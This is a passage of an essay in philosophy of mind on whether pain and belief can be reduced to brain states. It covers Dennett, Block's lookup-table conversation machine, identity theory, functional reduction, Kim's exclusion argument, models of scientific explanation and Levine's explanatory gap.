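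Dennett thinks it is usually true or false that a person believes the stove is on, and that the pattern that makes it true is there before anyone looks, so he is not a strict instrumentalist. He also takes a position on what beliefs are, which a methodological instrumentalist would leave open. A strict instrumentalist would say about every case what Dennett says only about cases like Ella's, where equally good accounts conflict.

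### Is the pattern enough?

Jerry Fodor thought beliefs needed more than a pattern in behaviour to be real. As Dennett reports his view, the brain must contain sentence-like structures that correspond to beliefs, written in a "language of thought". On this view, an orderly process in the brain produces people's untidy behaviour, just as an orderly program produced the noisy bar codes.

Dennett replies that order can appear without an orderly process behind it. He made another image by scattering black dots most thickly around five positions in each row, with no sharp edges. He then repeatedly placed a small window at random on the image, each time giving every dot in the window the colour of the majority. The result looked much like the bar code, including its sharp edges. He thinks putting beliefs into words sharpens them in a similar way. He imagines a diner who asks for baked beans and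 gets the reply "How many?" The diner had no number in mind, but would now have to give one.

Only research on the brain can decide whether Fodor is right about its structure. In 1981, Dennett expected some version of the language of thought to prove correct, mainly because nobody had a detailed alternative. Artificial neural networks weakened that argument a few years later by performing some of the same functions without sentence-like structures. But on Dennett's view, people have beliefs whether or not Fodor is right.

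Dennett argues that a belief can be a cause even if it is only a pattern. He asks us to compare a "Free Lunch" sign in a New York restaurant window with the same sign in Tokyo. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York, because more people there would come to believe that lunch was free. Changing the colour of the letters would matter less than changing what passers-by took them to mean. Researchers could test this by experiment, and for Dennett that is enough to make the belief a cause.

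Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, raises the opposite worry, that something could fit the pattern perfectly and not think at all. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers who list every one in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats the search each time the person answers, matching the whole conversation so far. The machine can keep up its side of any hour-long conversation, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of anything clever it says, such as a pun.

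Nobody could build this machine, because even if people had only a thousand possible remarks at each of ten turns, the list would need 10³⁰ branches. But Dennett's claim is about what believing is, so an impossible machine can still count against it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. That is hard to accept if the machine never says anything wrong. Block's example seems to show that there is more to thinking than good behaviour. But it gives us much less reason to stop judging people by their behaviour, since anything small enough to exist must produce its replies in a way that needs less storage.

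Critics have also accused Dennett of circular reasoning. If people have beliefs because it is useful to ascribe beliefs to them, whoever does the ascribing must already have beliefs. Dennett can answer that the pattern would be there even if nobody described it. He adds that any creature that observes and predicts, including a Martian, already treats itself as having beliefs. This answer works for the belief about the stove but less well for Ella, because choosing between Jones's account and Brown's depends on the chooser's purposes, which are among the states the theory was supposed to explain.

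### Too many patterns

Dennett grants thermostats a few very simple beliefs and sees no sharp line between them and us. A thermostat's beliefs are barely about heat, since someone could connect the same device to a water tank and it would control the water level instead. The more ways a system has of sensing and acting, the harder it is to move to a different job, and the more definite its beliefs become.

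A determined interpreter could go much further, pairing each flicker of a candle with a move from a famous chess game and claiming that the candle was playing chess. In *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Tyler Millhouse proposed a stricter test, which measures how hard it is to translate a physical thing's states into the pattern by the length of the computer program needed to do it. For the chess player in the Game of Life, a fairly short program might do, because a given stream of gliders always stands for the same move. For the candle, the program would have to list the whole game, so all the chess would be in the program. The Santa Fe Institute illustrates the danger with a brain scan of a dead salmon, in which an interpreter could find patterns that were not there.

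Millhouse's test may also exclude Block's machine. When we treat someone as thinking, we attribute steps to them, such as remembering a fact and drawing a conclusion from it. A simple translation might match those steps to states of a brain, but the machine only looks up its place in a list, so the translation would have to supply the steps. Anyone who excludes the machine on these grounds has come closer to Fodor's view, because they now count what happens inside the head. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, instead criticises tests of this kind and treats every pattern as evidence of some structure in the world. That is easier to accept for scientific data in general than for beliefs, because we want to know which things have beliefs and which don't.

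### From beliefs to experiences

None of this yet covers what a pain is like, since an observer who takes the intentional stance would make the same predictions however the pain felt. Block points out that a perfect actor could behave exactly as if in pain without being in pain, whereas anyone who could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would seem to have to be intelligent, with Block's machine as the exception. Dennett's method for studying experience, heterophenomenology, treats people's reports as evidence of how things seem to them without assuming that the reports are true.

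Halpin (2026), in *Constructivism for Consciousness*, extends Dennett's treatment of belief to experience, using David Lewis's account of chance as a model. Suppose physicists say that a radon atom has a one-in-two chance of decaying within four days. All that ever happens is that some atoms decay sooner than others. On Lewis's view, the statement about chance is true because it follows from the best system, the theory that summarises all events with the best balance of simplicity and information. Halpin lets each science have its own best system, in concepts that suit its purposes. If the best system needs a concept, that vindicates it, even if nobody can define it in physical terms.

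For experience, the relevant science is everyday psychology, in which people say what they and others see and feel. Halpin illustrates the idea with the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that the brain keeps a simplified description of its own attention. In words, the description would be something like "I see the red apple, but my rival doesn't". On Halpin's account, the person at the stove is in pain if an ideal version of everyday psychology implies that they are. Halpin does not identify the pain with a brain state, just as Lewis did not identify chances with arrangements of atoms.

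Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, starts from the problem that the same pattern of light can come from a snake or from a stick that looks like one. Someone who left such a stick in the grass should conclude that it is still there, while someone else should probably jump back. So a brain can't just follow the rule that this pattern means a snake. In artificial intelligence, the standard solution is to add *sensor variables* to a system's model of the world. The input fixes the value of a sensor variable, and the system combines that value with what it already believes to work out what is probably in the grass.

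Schwarz suggests that our brains do the same. The value of a sensor variable is logically independent of every claim about the physical world. A creature with such a brain would therefore be certain of something that no physical fact seemed to settle, even in a purely physical world. Schwarz calls claims about the variable's value "imaginary" propositions, after the imaginary numbers. They help the creature form beliefs about snakes and stoves without describing anything in objective reality.

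### Would the hand hurt if nobody had a use for the concept?

On Halpin's account, the person would still be in pain if they burned their hand alone and never told anyone. Halpin compares a human who is the only creature in the world to a lone electron. We would still say that the electron had a negative charge, even with nothing for it to repel, because we would apply our own physics to it. In the same way, we would apply our own psychology to the lone human.

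So the pain depends on whether the best everyday psychology needs the concept of pain, not on whether anyone is using the concept at the time. But the best everyday psychology might not need it. If brain science replaced talk of beliefs with a better system, as the Churchlands expect, people might come to accept that they had never had beliefs. If the better system also had no concept of pain, burned hands would hurt just as much. Halpin thinks that creatures like us can't do without the everyday point of view, because a brain has to keep track of its own attention to avoid distraction. That may be true, but it seems to be the wrong sort of fact to determine whether something hurts.

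Ties between systems are also harder to accept for pains than for beliefs. There may be no fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs. But suppose two equally good versions of everyday psychology disagreed about whether a lightly sedated patient was in pain. Halpin would apparently have to say there was no fact about that either, which the patient would find hard to believe.

Halpin mentions the objection that we know our feelings directly, whereas chance is only a theoretical posit, but leaves it for another occasion. The objection seems more serious than Halpin allows, because people, unlike radon atoms, have their own view of whether a theory describes them correctly. Halpin does answer the complaint that the account fails to convey what pain is like, replying that a theory of justice doesn't give anyone a visceral sense of the injustice of slavery. That reply is fair. The account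 could be right about what pain depends on without conveying what pain is like.

On Schwarz's account, the relevant usefulness is to the sufferer's own brain. Schwarz imagines Bob, who lives in a purely physical world and burns his fingers. His sensor variables take a certain value, and he utters a sentence that works roughly like "I am feeling pain" in English. Schwarz is inclined to call the sentence true, because Bob is in exactly the state in which the rules of his language make it appropriate. In a stricter sense, it is neither true nor false, because it doesn't represent the world as being any particular way.

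In a blog post about *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, Schwarz compares this with non-cognitivism about morals, the view that moral judgements do something other than describe facts. Learning all this shouldn't make Bob stop believing that he is in pain. If he gave no credence to any imaginary proposition, his brain could no longer use sensory input to update its picture of the world.

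Bob's pain therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the concept of pain useful, and he could be in the same state without having a language. But Schwarz gives up the idea that "it hurts" describes a further fact about the world. The theory of sensor variables explains why a purely physical creature would be convinced that its pains were something more, but this is not by itself a reason to think that we are purely physical creatures. A reader of the blog post suggested accepting the explanation and adding that there are phenomenal facts. Schwarz replied that, roughly, a genuine truth is one that an ideal reasoner could work out from a complete physical description of the world. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept everything Schwarz says about the brain and still hold that "the hand hurts" states a fact about the world.

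## What an ontological reduction of a mental state would be

If "the hand hurts" states a fact about the world, a physicalist has to show that this fact is nothing over and above physical facts. Philosophers have proposed four main models of how to show this. A scientist might derive the laws of pain from laws about the brain, identify pain with a kind of brain activity, define pain by what it does and then find whatever in the brain does that, or deduce that the hand hurts from a complete physical description of the world. Supporters of every model cite heat or temperature as a reduction that worked, and the simplest case is a gas in a sealed box.

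### Reducing the temperature of a gas

Experiments on thin gases show that pressure times volume is proportional to temperature measured from absolute zero. Physicists write this as pV = NkT, where N is the number of molecules and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

We can also work out the pressure without mentioning temperature, by treating the gas as N tiny balls of mass m that obey Newton's laws, in a cube with sides of length L.

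1. A molecule that hits a wall at speed v bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mv.
2. It crosses the box and returns after 2L/v seconds. Its average push on the wall is therefore 2mv divided by 2L/v, which is mv²/L.
3. The pressure is the push of all N molecules divided by the wall's area, L². Since the volume is L³, pV equals N times the average of mv².
4. Here v is only the speed towards one wall. The molecules move equally in all three directions, so the average of mv² is a third of what it would be for their full speed. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the full speed squared, so pV equals N times two-thirds of the mean kinetic energy.

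Both calculations give pV, so the mean kinetic energy must be (3/2)kT. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, that is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. If the gas is helium, its atoms typically travel at nearly 1,400 metres per second. Heating the box to 330 kelvin raises both their mean energy and the pressure by a tenth.

The calculation about molecules and walls doesn't include the term "temperature", so a physicist needs a link between temperature and kinetic energy to derive a thermometer reading from it. The four models differ on what kind of link this is.

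### Bridge laws

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel, writing in the 1950s and 1960s, took the link to be an extra law. (He is not Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like to be a bat.) On his model, scientists reduce a theory by deriving its laws from those of a more basic theory, together with *bridge laws* that connect the two vocabularies. As philosophers usually understand the model, each property in the theory being reduced needs a bridge law pairing it with a property in the more basic one, so that neither occurs without the other. For the gas, the bridge law is that the temperature is T exactly when the mean kinetic energy is (3/2)kT. Adding this law to the calculation about molecules gives pV = NkT.

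The same can be done for pain, at least in theory. Suppose neuroscientists discover that people wince when their C-fibres fire, and that people are in pain just when their C-fibres fire. It follows that people in pain wince. C-fibres are real nerve fibres, but philosophers use the name as a placeholder for whatever brain activity goes with pain. The second discovery is a bridge law, and the pain signature that Wager and colleagues found is a rough version of one.

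Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, objects that this kind of reduction is philosophically empty, because many dualists could accept it. Leibniz, for example, held that God set mind and body in step at the beginning of time, so they always match although neither affects the other. Leibniz could have endorsed the bridge law about C-fibres and the whole derivation. Feigl (1958), in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, calls a set of such laws a "dictionary" between physical and mental states. With a good enough dictionary, a scientist could predict pains from brain states without knowing what pain is, which would satisfy a methodological instrumentalist.

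### Identities

In the 1950s, U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart proposed a stronger link than Leibniz could have accepted. On their identity theory, a sensation *is* a brain process rather than something that accompanies one. Lightning is an electrical discharge, and water is H₂O, in the same sense. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), the identity theorists took all such identities to be contingent, meaning true but such that they might have been false, and thought that people could learn them only from experience. As philosophers, they had to answer the objection that a pain could not be a brain process, and to show what science would gain if it were one.

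Reducing pain in this way would require evidence that pain and the state it is reduced to are one thing rather than two. The temperature of a gas shows what such evidence might look like. Molecular motion pushes up the mercury in a thermometer, raises the pressure and spreads from hot things to cold ones. These are the effects we attribute to temperature, so a temperature separate from the motion would have none left to produce.

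Neuroscientists might similarly show that firing C-fibres make people wince, ask for ice and rate their pain a "seven". A doubter could accept this and still ask about the feeling of pain, which does not seem to be another function that something in the brain performs. Pain might still be identical to C-fibre firing, but listing what C-fibres do would not be enough to show that it is.

### Defining pain by its role

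David Lewis, David Armstrong and Jaegwon Kim all tried to get the link from the meaning of the word "pain". Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, starts from folk psychology, the shared and mostly unspoken knowledge that people use to understand one another. Folk psychology gives each mental state a typical causal role. Applied to pain, Lewis's argument is short:

1. Pain is the state that occupies the pain role: injuries typically cause it, and it typically causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop.
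2. C-fibre firing occupies that role.
3. Therefore, pain is C-fibre firing.

In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, Block reports that Frank Jackson reduces the temperature of gases in the same way. Temperature in gases is whatever plays the temperature role in them, mean kinetic energy plays that role, and so temperature in gases is mean kinetic energy. The first premise comes from the concept of temperature and the second from experiment, so there is no bridge law left to explain.

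In a functional reduction, we define a mental state by its causal role and then find the physical state that fills the role. Kim gives the example of Jones, whose C-fibres are firing. Suppose being in pain is by definition being in a state that damage causes and that makes people wince and groan. If C-fibre firing is such a state, it follows that Jones is in pain. William James complained in 1890 that psychologists could only record which sensations accompany which brain processes, and could not explain why. The great attraction of functional reduction is that, according to Kim, it would provide that explanation.

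But the argument works only if the definition is right. Kim thinks an itch could in principle have the causes and effects that pain has in us, and if so, the definition would count the itch as a pain. Lewis did not share this worry. He required only that a state typically fill the role, so he could also allow that someone completely paralysed might be in pain but never show it. This accounts for pains that lack their usual effects, but it does not help with the itch, which has the right causes and effects but the wrong feeling.

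### Deducing the pain from physics

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, argue that a reduction does not need a definition. Suppose Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but most people can tell from the details of the case and their grasp of the concept that it isn't knowledge, even though philosophers have tried for decades to define the word without success. Chalmers and Jackson think an ideal reasoner with enough information could likewise work out where there is water or heat without a definition of either.

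The information has four parts:

- *Physics.* This is the complete truth about particles, fields and their laws.
- *A statement that there is nothing else.* Without it, the reasoner could not rule out what Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, call ghost heat, a non-physical substance that does the work of heat alongside the molecules.
- *A marker that says "you are here".* Some distant planet may have lakes of a different liquid that looks just like water.
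- *The complete truth about what everyone experiences.* Whether a thing is hot may depend partly on whether it causes sensations of heat.

For pain, the last part would assume what the reasoner is supposed to deduce, so the other three would have to be enough. Chalmers and Jackson take no position in this paper on whether they are, but they mention familiar reasons for doubt. The physical description covers structure and movement in full detail, yet it still seems conceivable that someone who fits it exactly has a different experience, or none. They conclude that if the pain does not follow from the description, nobody can reductively explain it.

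Block and Stalnaker reply that facts about water don't follow from physics either, so the failure would not be peculiar to experience. They imagine a woman who has never heard of molecules and is given a complete theory of physics and a description of the H₂O in a boiling pot. She still can't deduce that the H₂O is boiling, because for all she knows the liquid around her is something else. Chalmers and Jackson answer that she is missing a "you are here" marker and can work out the rest once she has it. This seems right about the pot, but it is much harder to say what sort of marker would help someone deduce from physics that a burn hurts.

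Block and Stalnaker also doubt that such deductions rely on concepts alone. When people decide what would count as water in a strange situation, they draw on learned scientific habits, such as a preference for simple theories. Chalmers and Jackson grant that experience shapes people's concepts, but deny that it has to justify the inference once the full description is available.

### The same pain in different brains

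An octopus may well feel pain, though its nervous system is very different from ours. If it does, pain can't be identical to human C-fibre firing, and it can't be a bridge law that creatures are in pain just when their C-fibres fire. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor made this argument against reduction famous in the 1960s and 1970s. A state is *multiply realisable* if creatures can be in it by virtue of different physical states.

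Kim replies that a reduction can be local. Researchers can look for the state that fills the pain role in humans, in dogs or Martians, or even in a single person on a single day. Each individual pain is then nothing more than the physical state that fills the role on that occasion. Temperature gives some support to this reply. Jackson's argument applies only to gases, and Feigl notes that physicists could not reduce heat radiation to mechanics as they had other kinds of heat. Yet few people conclude from this that temperature is not physical.

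The drawback, which Kim accepts, is that pain in general would then have no single set of causal powers, so we might learn little about pain in an octopus from discoveries about human pain.

Block has a further objection, which local reductions do not answer. Phenobarbital and diazepam have different chemical structures, but each contains something that causes sleep, and nobody expects them to share anything deeper. Two pains, though, might also feel alike. Block argues that a physicalist has to say what physical similarity this likeness consists in. Listing one brain state for each pain, as a local reduction does, doesn't identify that similarity.

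Block's objection applies even within one person, because Kim allows that different brain states might underlie the same person's pain at different times. If yesterday's burn and today's feel the same to someone who remembers both, the two pains presumably have something in common besides making the person wince. The objection therefore doesn't depend on whether an octopus's pain feels anything like ours, which we don't know.

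### Why not leave pain unreduced?

Given these difficulties, someone might prefer to say that pain depends on the brain but does not reduce to anything in it. Kim's exclusion argument is meant to show that, on this view, pain could not cause anything.

Suppose the pain in the burned hand makes the person afraid of the stove. The argument uses four claims:

1. *Supervenience.* What happens in a person's body completely settles what happens in their mind.
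2. *Causal closure.* If a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time.
3. *Exclusion.* If one event is sufficient to cause an effect, no other event at the same time also causes it, unless the effect is overdetermined, as when two bullets hit someone at once and either would have killed.
4. *Irreducibility.* The pain is distinct from the brain activity it depends on.

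By supervenience, the fear depends on some brain state. Once that state exists, so does the fear, whatever came before. The pain can therefore cause the fear only by causing that brain state. But the brain activity underlying the pain is already sufficient to cause it, so the brain state would have two sufficient causes. Kim does not think every such case is like the two bullets, so one of the causes must be rejected. Rejecting the physical one would not help, because by causal closure the brain state must have a physical cause anyway. So the pain does not cause the fear. Kim compares the pain and the fear to successive shadows of a moving car, which follow each other reliably although none causes the next.

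The argument also applies to the person's actions. If it is sound and pain is irreducible, the hurt plays no part in making the person reach for the cold tap or say "seven". Kim finds that hard to accept, because when we hold people responsible for their actions we assume that their mental states move their limbs, and we can learn about the world only if things cause experiences and experiences cause beliefs. Yet Kim also thinks that much of cognitive science is done as if experience made no difference to behaviour, an attitude Kim calls "methodological epiphenomenalism".

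Someone who wants to keep irreducible pains as causes could reject causal closure. Feigl imagines a boy beside a billiard table who occasionally pushes a ball, so that the laws of mechanics and the positions of the balls are no longer enough to predict the game. If minds interfered with brains in this way, researchers could in principle detect it. Feigl tentatively expects them to find no such interference.

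Melnyk, in *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, a review of Kim's book, disputes the exclusion claim instead. Drinking five whiskies is sufficient to make Melnyk tipsy, and so is drinking the alcohol in them. These are different causes, because whisky isn't pure alcohol, but they are much more closely related than two bullets that hit the same victim. Melnyk thinks a pain and the brain activity that realises it could be related closely enough for both to be causes.

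This is a good objection, but it mostly helps physicalists. The whisky and the alcohol don't compete, because the alcohol is part of the whisky. Someone who believes that the hurt is something extra, not made up of brain activity, cannot say anything similar about pain.

### Kim's conclusion: beliefs reduce, feelings do not

Kim does not conclude that every mental state must be reducible. An argument that irreducible pains would cause nothing does not show that pains are reducible, because pains might be irreducible and cause nothing.

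Kim thinks that beliefs and desires are reducible, because it would make no sense to deny that a creature had beliefs if it matched us in both behaviour and the causal roles of its inner states. Melnyk thinks this argument is too hasty, and mentions Block's conversation machine as a possible counterexample. The machine doesn't seem a strong counterexample, because it looks up its replies in a list, which gives its inner states different causal roles from ours. But Kim's argument still relies heavily on what people would be willing to say about an imaginary creature.

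Kim treats *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience, differently. Two people might both stop at red lights and call tomatoes red, even though tomatoes look to one of them the way grass looks to the other. If such a swap is possible, an experience's causal role does not determine its felt quality, so no functional definition can capture that quality. Kim's argument does not require the stronger assumption that a physical duplicate of a person could feel nothing at all.

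Kim thinks some facts about qualia do reduce. The people with swapped colours can both tell a tomato from grass, because the tomato and the grass look different to each of them, and this difference shows in what they do. So a scientist could reduce the fact that a burn feels different from an itch, but not how either of them feels. Kim calls the resulting position physicalism "or something near enough", but acknowledges that the felt qualities it leaves unreduced may be the only things that ultimately matter to us.

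Melnyk points out a way to resist this conclusion. The cases of the itch and the swapped colours show, at most, that our *concept* of pain is not the concept of a causal role. Scientists might still discover that pain itself is a state with that role, just as they discovered that water is H₂O even though the concept of water doesn't include being H₂O. Whether anyone could have good evidence for such a discovery depends on what an identity explains.

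### What an identity explains

Suppose a certain kind of brain activity occurs exactly when people are in pain. Lipton (1998) gives four possible explanations in *Binding the Mind*. The correlation could be a coincidence. Something else could cause both, as an electrical discharge causes the flash of lightning and the thunder. One could cause the other. Or the pain and the brain activity could be the same thing.

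In *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, Kriegel speaks of *constitution* where Lipton speaks of identity. In Kriegel's example, shoplifting constitutes lawbreaking rather than causing it, because in those circumstances there is nothing more to breaking the law than taking the goods. Constitution is a looser relation than general identity, since people can also break the law by speeding. Someone who says that brain activity constitutes pain can likewise allow that different activity constitutes pain in an octopus.

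Experiments can often distinguish between these explanations. Barometer readings predict the weather, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring rain, so the readings don't cause the weather. Location can also rule out identity, since things in different places cannot be identical. These tests are less helpful with pain. Giving people remifentanil weakened both their reported pain and the brain signature, as we would expect whether the brain activity causes the pain or constitutes it. Location doesn't settle the matter either. The person feels the pain in the hand, but people also feel pain in limbs they have lost, so the place where a pain is felt may not be where it is.

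Kriegel considers two other tests and doubts that either would work. One is timing, since a cause usually comes before its effect, whereas nothing comes before itself. Suppose one brain state gives way to another just as a pain begins. The timings fit both views, because someone who thinks the brain causes pain can choose the earlier state as the cause, and someone who thinks the brain constitutes pain can choose the later one. Researchers also rely on the person noticing the pain, and they can't subtract the time this takes without knowing exactly when the noticing began. But noticing is itself a conscious state, so timing it raises the same problem.

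Kriegel's other test is to look for intermediate steps. A struck match lights through a series of chemical reactions, but there are no steps between water and H₂O. This test can't settle the question, because dualists such as David Chalmers hold that the link between brain and experience is a basic law of nature, so they don't expect any steps either. Kriegel allows that someone may eventually invent a better test. For now, as Benjamin Kozuch and Uriah Kriegel observe in *Correlation, causation, constitution*, even a perfect neural correlate would leave open what explains the correlation.

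Lipton recommends that scientists look for the causes of experience and leave the question of identity to philosophers. This resembles methodological instrumentalism, but Lipton expects science to go beyond prediction and explain what causes an experience such as pain.

If experiments can't decide between physicalism and dualism, simplicity might. Smart argued that a theory with one kind of thing is better than a theory with two. Kriegel replies that simplicity is a good guide to the truth only in some cases. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, and it is more likely that tailbones originated once, in a shared ancestor, than twice. But both hypotheses involve the same kinds of thing and differ only over how many times tailbones originated. The physicalist and the dualist disagree about how many *kinds* of thing there are, and it is less clear why a world with fewer kinds should be more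 probable.

Another argument for identities is that they provide explanations we would otherwise lack. Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, reports Block's example of freezing water. Physicists can explain why H₂O molecules form a lattice when their mean kinetic energy falls. If water is H₂O, temperature is mean kinetic energy and freezing is lattice formation, the same account explains why cooling water makes it freeze. Kim objects that the identities are only "rewrite rules", which restate a finished explanation in other words. Block answers that a person can know that the water has frozen without knowing that a lattice has formed, so it is a real gain to explain the event described as freezing.

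Kim seems right that an identity adds no new cause, but it can still be useful because it removes a question. Someone who accepts that water is H₂O need not wonder why the two are always found together. Melnyk similarly argues that a hypothesis gains support if it leaves fewer things and laws unexplained than its rivals do. By that standard, an identity between pain and brain activity has an advantage over a bare law connecting them, provided the identity doesn't itself need an explanation.

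### Does an identity need explaining?

Block and Stalnaker say that "identities don't have explanations". Cicero and Tully were the same man, and a historian can explain how he came to have both names, but not why he was himself. If pain is identical to C-fibre firing, it is a mistake to ask why C-fibre firing gives rise to pain, because nothing gives rise to itself. On this view, there is no explanatory gap (the apparent failure of physical facts to explain why an experience feels as it does) for scientists to close.

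Chalmers and Jackson think this confuses what there is with what people can work out. Perhaps nothing *makes* Mark Twain identical to Samuel Clemens, but someone who knew that Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and published it under the name "Mark Twain" could deduce that Twain was Clemens. Someone who knew everything DNA does in reproduction could likewise deduce that genes are DNA. But if nobody could deduce an identity between pain and brain activity from any amount of information about the brain, we would have to take that identity as basic, and it would play the same role in explanations as a dualist's basic law.

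Morris thinks that identity theorists won't be persuaded, because they usually deny that anyone can deduce even ordinary scientific identities in this way. But Morris finds a tension in their position. They rely on identities to explain other things, so people must learn more from an identity than that a thing is itself. And if they do, one identity can help explain another. If water is the stuff in this glass, and the stuff in this glass is H₂O, that is at least a shallow explanation of why water is H₂O. Morris adds that identity theorists could concede this without much damage to their view.

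That kind of shallow explanation would not satisfy someone who wonders why a burn hurts. Someone who doubts that water is H₂O can learn what H₂O does until they have no questions left. But learning what C-fibres do fully explains only why a person with a burn winces and says "seven", not why the burn hurts.

That does not prove the identity false, but Chalmers and Jackson argue that it counts against the identity, since in every other case they know of, a basic link between two natural phenomena is a law rather than an identity. An identity theorist can reply that pain is the exception. If the theorist is right, they have said what pain is, and ontological reduction has succeeded. But they still could not show, from the facts about the brain, why that activity should hurt.

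## Is prediction and control enough for an explanation?

Whether neuroscientists could ever explain why a burn hurts depends partly on what counts as an explanation. On some accounts, they need only show that the pain was to be expected, or find out what would have prevented it. On a stricter account, they would have to show that, given the physical facts, the pain had to occur.

### Explaining as predicting

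When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside the tube. Then the mercury warms and rises, because it expands much more than glass.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treat this explanation as an argument. Some of its premises describe the situation, such as that the tube is glass and the water is hot. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The conclusion is that the mercury drops and then rises. An argument like this is a good explanation if it meets four conditions:

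1. The conclusion follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include general laws, and the conclusion would not follow without them.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the premises.
4. The premises are true.

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from *nomos*, the Greek for "law". On this model, a prediction has the same logical form as an explanation and differs only in timing. The argument that explains why the mercury moved would have been a prediction if someone had given it beforehand.

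Suchting (1967) splits the symmetry between explanation and prediction into two claims. The first is that any adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. The second is that any adequate argument for a prediction could serve as an explanation. The second claim would help an instrumentalist most, because a theory that predicted every pain from true laws would then also explain every pain.

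Being able to predict an event doesn't seem to be enough to explain it. Suppose that a storm always follows when a barometer falls sharply. If the barometer has just fallen, we can infer that a storm is coming, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm, because low air pressure explains both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives two more counterexamples. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. The height of the pole and the laws of light explain the length of the shadow. Someone could also work out the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall. In the other example, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so gets pregnant, so it follows that Jones won't, but the pills are not the reason.

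Hempel's defenders could reply that the generalisation about men and pills is not a law of nature. They would then need a principled way to tell laws from other true generalisations, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

The claim that every explanation could have been a prediction is doubtful too. Michael Scriven pointed out that someone can explain a spilled inkwell by saying that their knee hit the desk, without stating any law. Hempel answered that saying the knock caused the spill tacitly refers to a law. Hempel and Oppenheim likewise consider a burst tyre an incomplete explanation of why a car overturned, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. Even if the explanation is incomplete, an investigator who finds the burst tyre has learned something important about why the car overturned.

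### Explaining as finding causes

A natural response to these cases is that explaining an event means identifying its causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), James Woodward holds that one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second or its probability. The intervention must work like an ideal experiment, affecting the outcome only through the supposed cause. A randomised drug trial is a good example, because chance alone decides who gets the drug.

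On Woodward's account, an explanation must also answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm but fails this test, because holding its needle still would not stop the storm. Birth control pills also fail to explain why Jones, a man, did not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them.

The generalisations in such an explanation don't have to hold everywhere. A spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched, until it breaks. Within its range, this rule correctly describes how stretching the spring a little more changes the force, so it can help to explain the force. This helps biologists and psychologists, who have few laws without exceptions.

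Woodward's standard comes close to "prediction and control", because anyone who knows what an intervention would change knows what they would need to do to control the outcome. But the intervention only has to be possible in principle, so the moon helps to explain the tides even though nobody can move it.

Philosophers known as the new mechanists think an explanation requires more than prediction and control. A trial can show that a drug helps people recover without showing how it works. To explain a nerve impulse, on their view, a scientist has to describe the cell membrane, its channels, the ions on each side, and the order in which the channels open and close. The new mechanists disagree about how much detail is enough. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse described channels opening and closing, but not the molecules that open and close them. Carl Craver therefore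 calls it only a "mechanism sketch", while critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

### Understanding and entailment

Mckilliam describes telling a friend's four-year-old daughter that snowflakes have six sides because of the shape of the water molecule. The explanation is correct, but the child doesn't understand it. She might be happier with a story about elf-like creatures who make snowflakes in the clouds and are fond of the number six. So a bad explanation can produce a feeling of understanding that a good one doesn't.

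J. D. Trout thinks the feeling of understanding comes mostly from hindsight and confirmation bias, and that it has led people to accept theories such as demonic possession. Others, including Peter Lipton, think it is sometimes a useful guide but agree that an explanation can succeed without it.

On Henk de Regt's more practical view, people understand a phenomenon when they can use a theory to predict and manipulate it, so a true theory that nobody could use would not be enough. This may be why scientists often prefer simplified models they know are partly false. A forecaster who understands storms in this sense can say what would happen if the sea were two degrees warmer, which someone who only reads a barometer cannot do.

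The strictest standard requires an explanation to logically entail what it explains. Levine illustrates this in *On Leaving Out What It's Like* with boiling water. As water gets hotter, its molecules move faster, and more of them can break free of the forces holding the liquid together. When the pressure of the escaping vapour reaches that of the atmosphere, large bubbles form and burst at the surface. Levine argues that someone who knows this story in enough detail can't coherently conceive of H₂O failing to boil at 212°F at sea level, as long as the rest of chemistry stays the same.

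Hempel's model also requires the conclusion to follow logically, but it allows any true law as a premise. A bridge law linking C-fibres to pain would therefore be enough to explain why someone whose C-fibres are firing is in pain. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, finds the model insufficient because such a law states that C-fibres and pain go together without explaining why they do.

### The explanatory gap

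Levine introduced the term "explanatory gap" for what remains unexplained. His argument amounts to this:

1. If a physical account fully explains a phenomenon, then nobody who understands the account can coherently conceive of everything in it being true while the phenomenon is absent.
2. However much someone learns about C-fibres, they can still coherently conceive of C-fibres firing without any pain.
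3. Therefore, no physical account of C-fibres fully explains pain.

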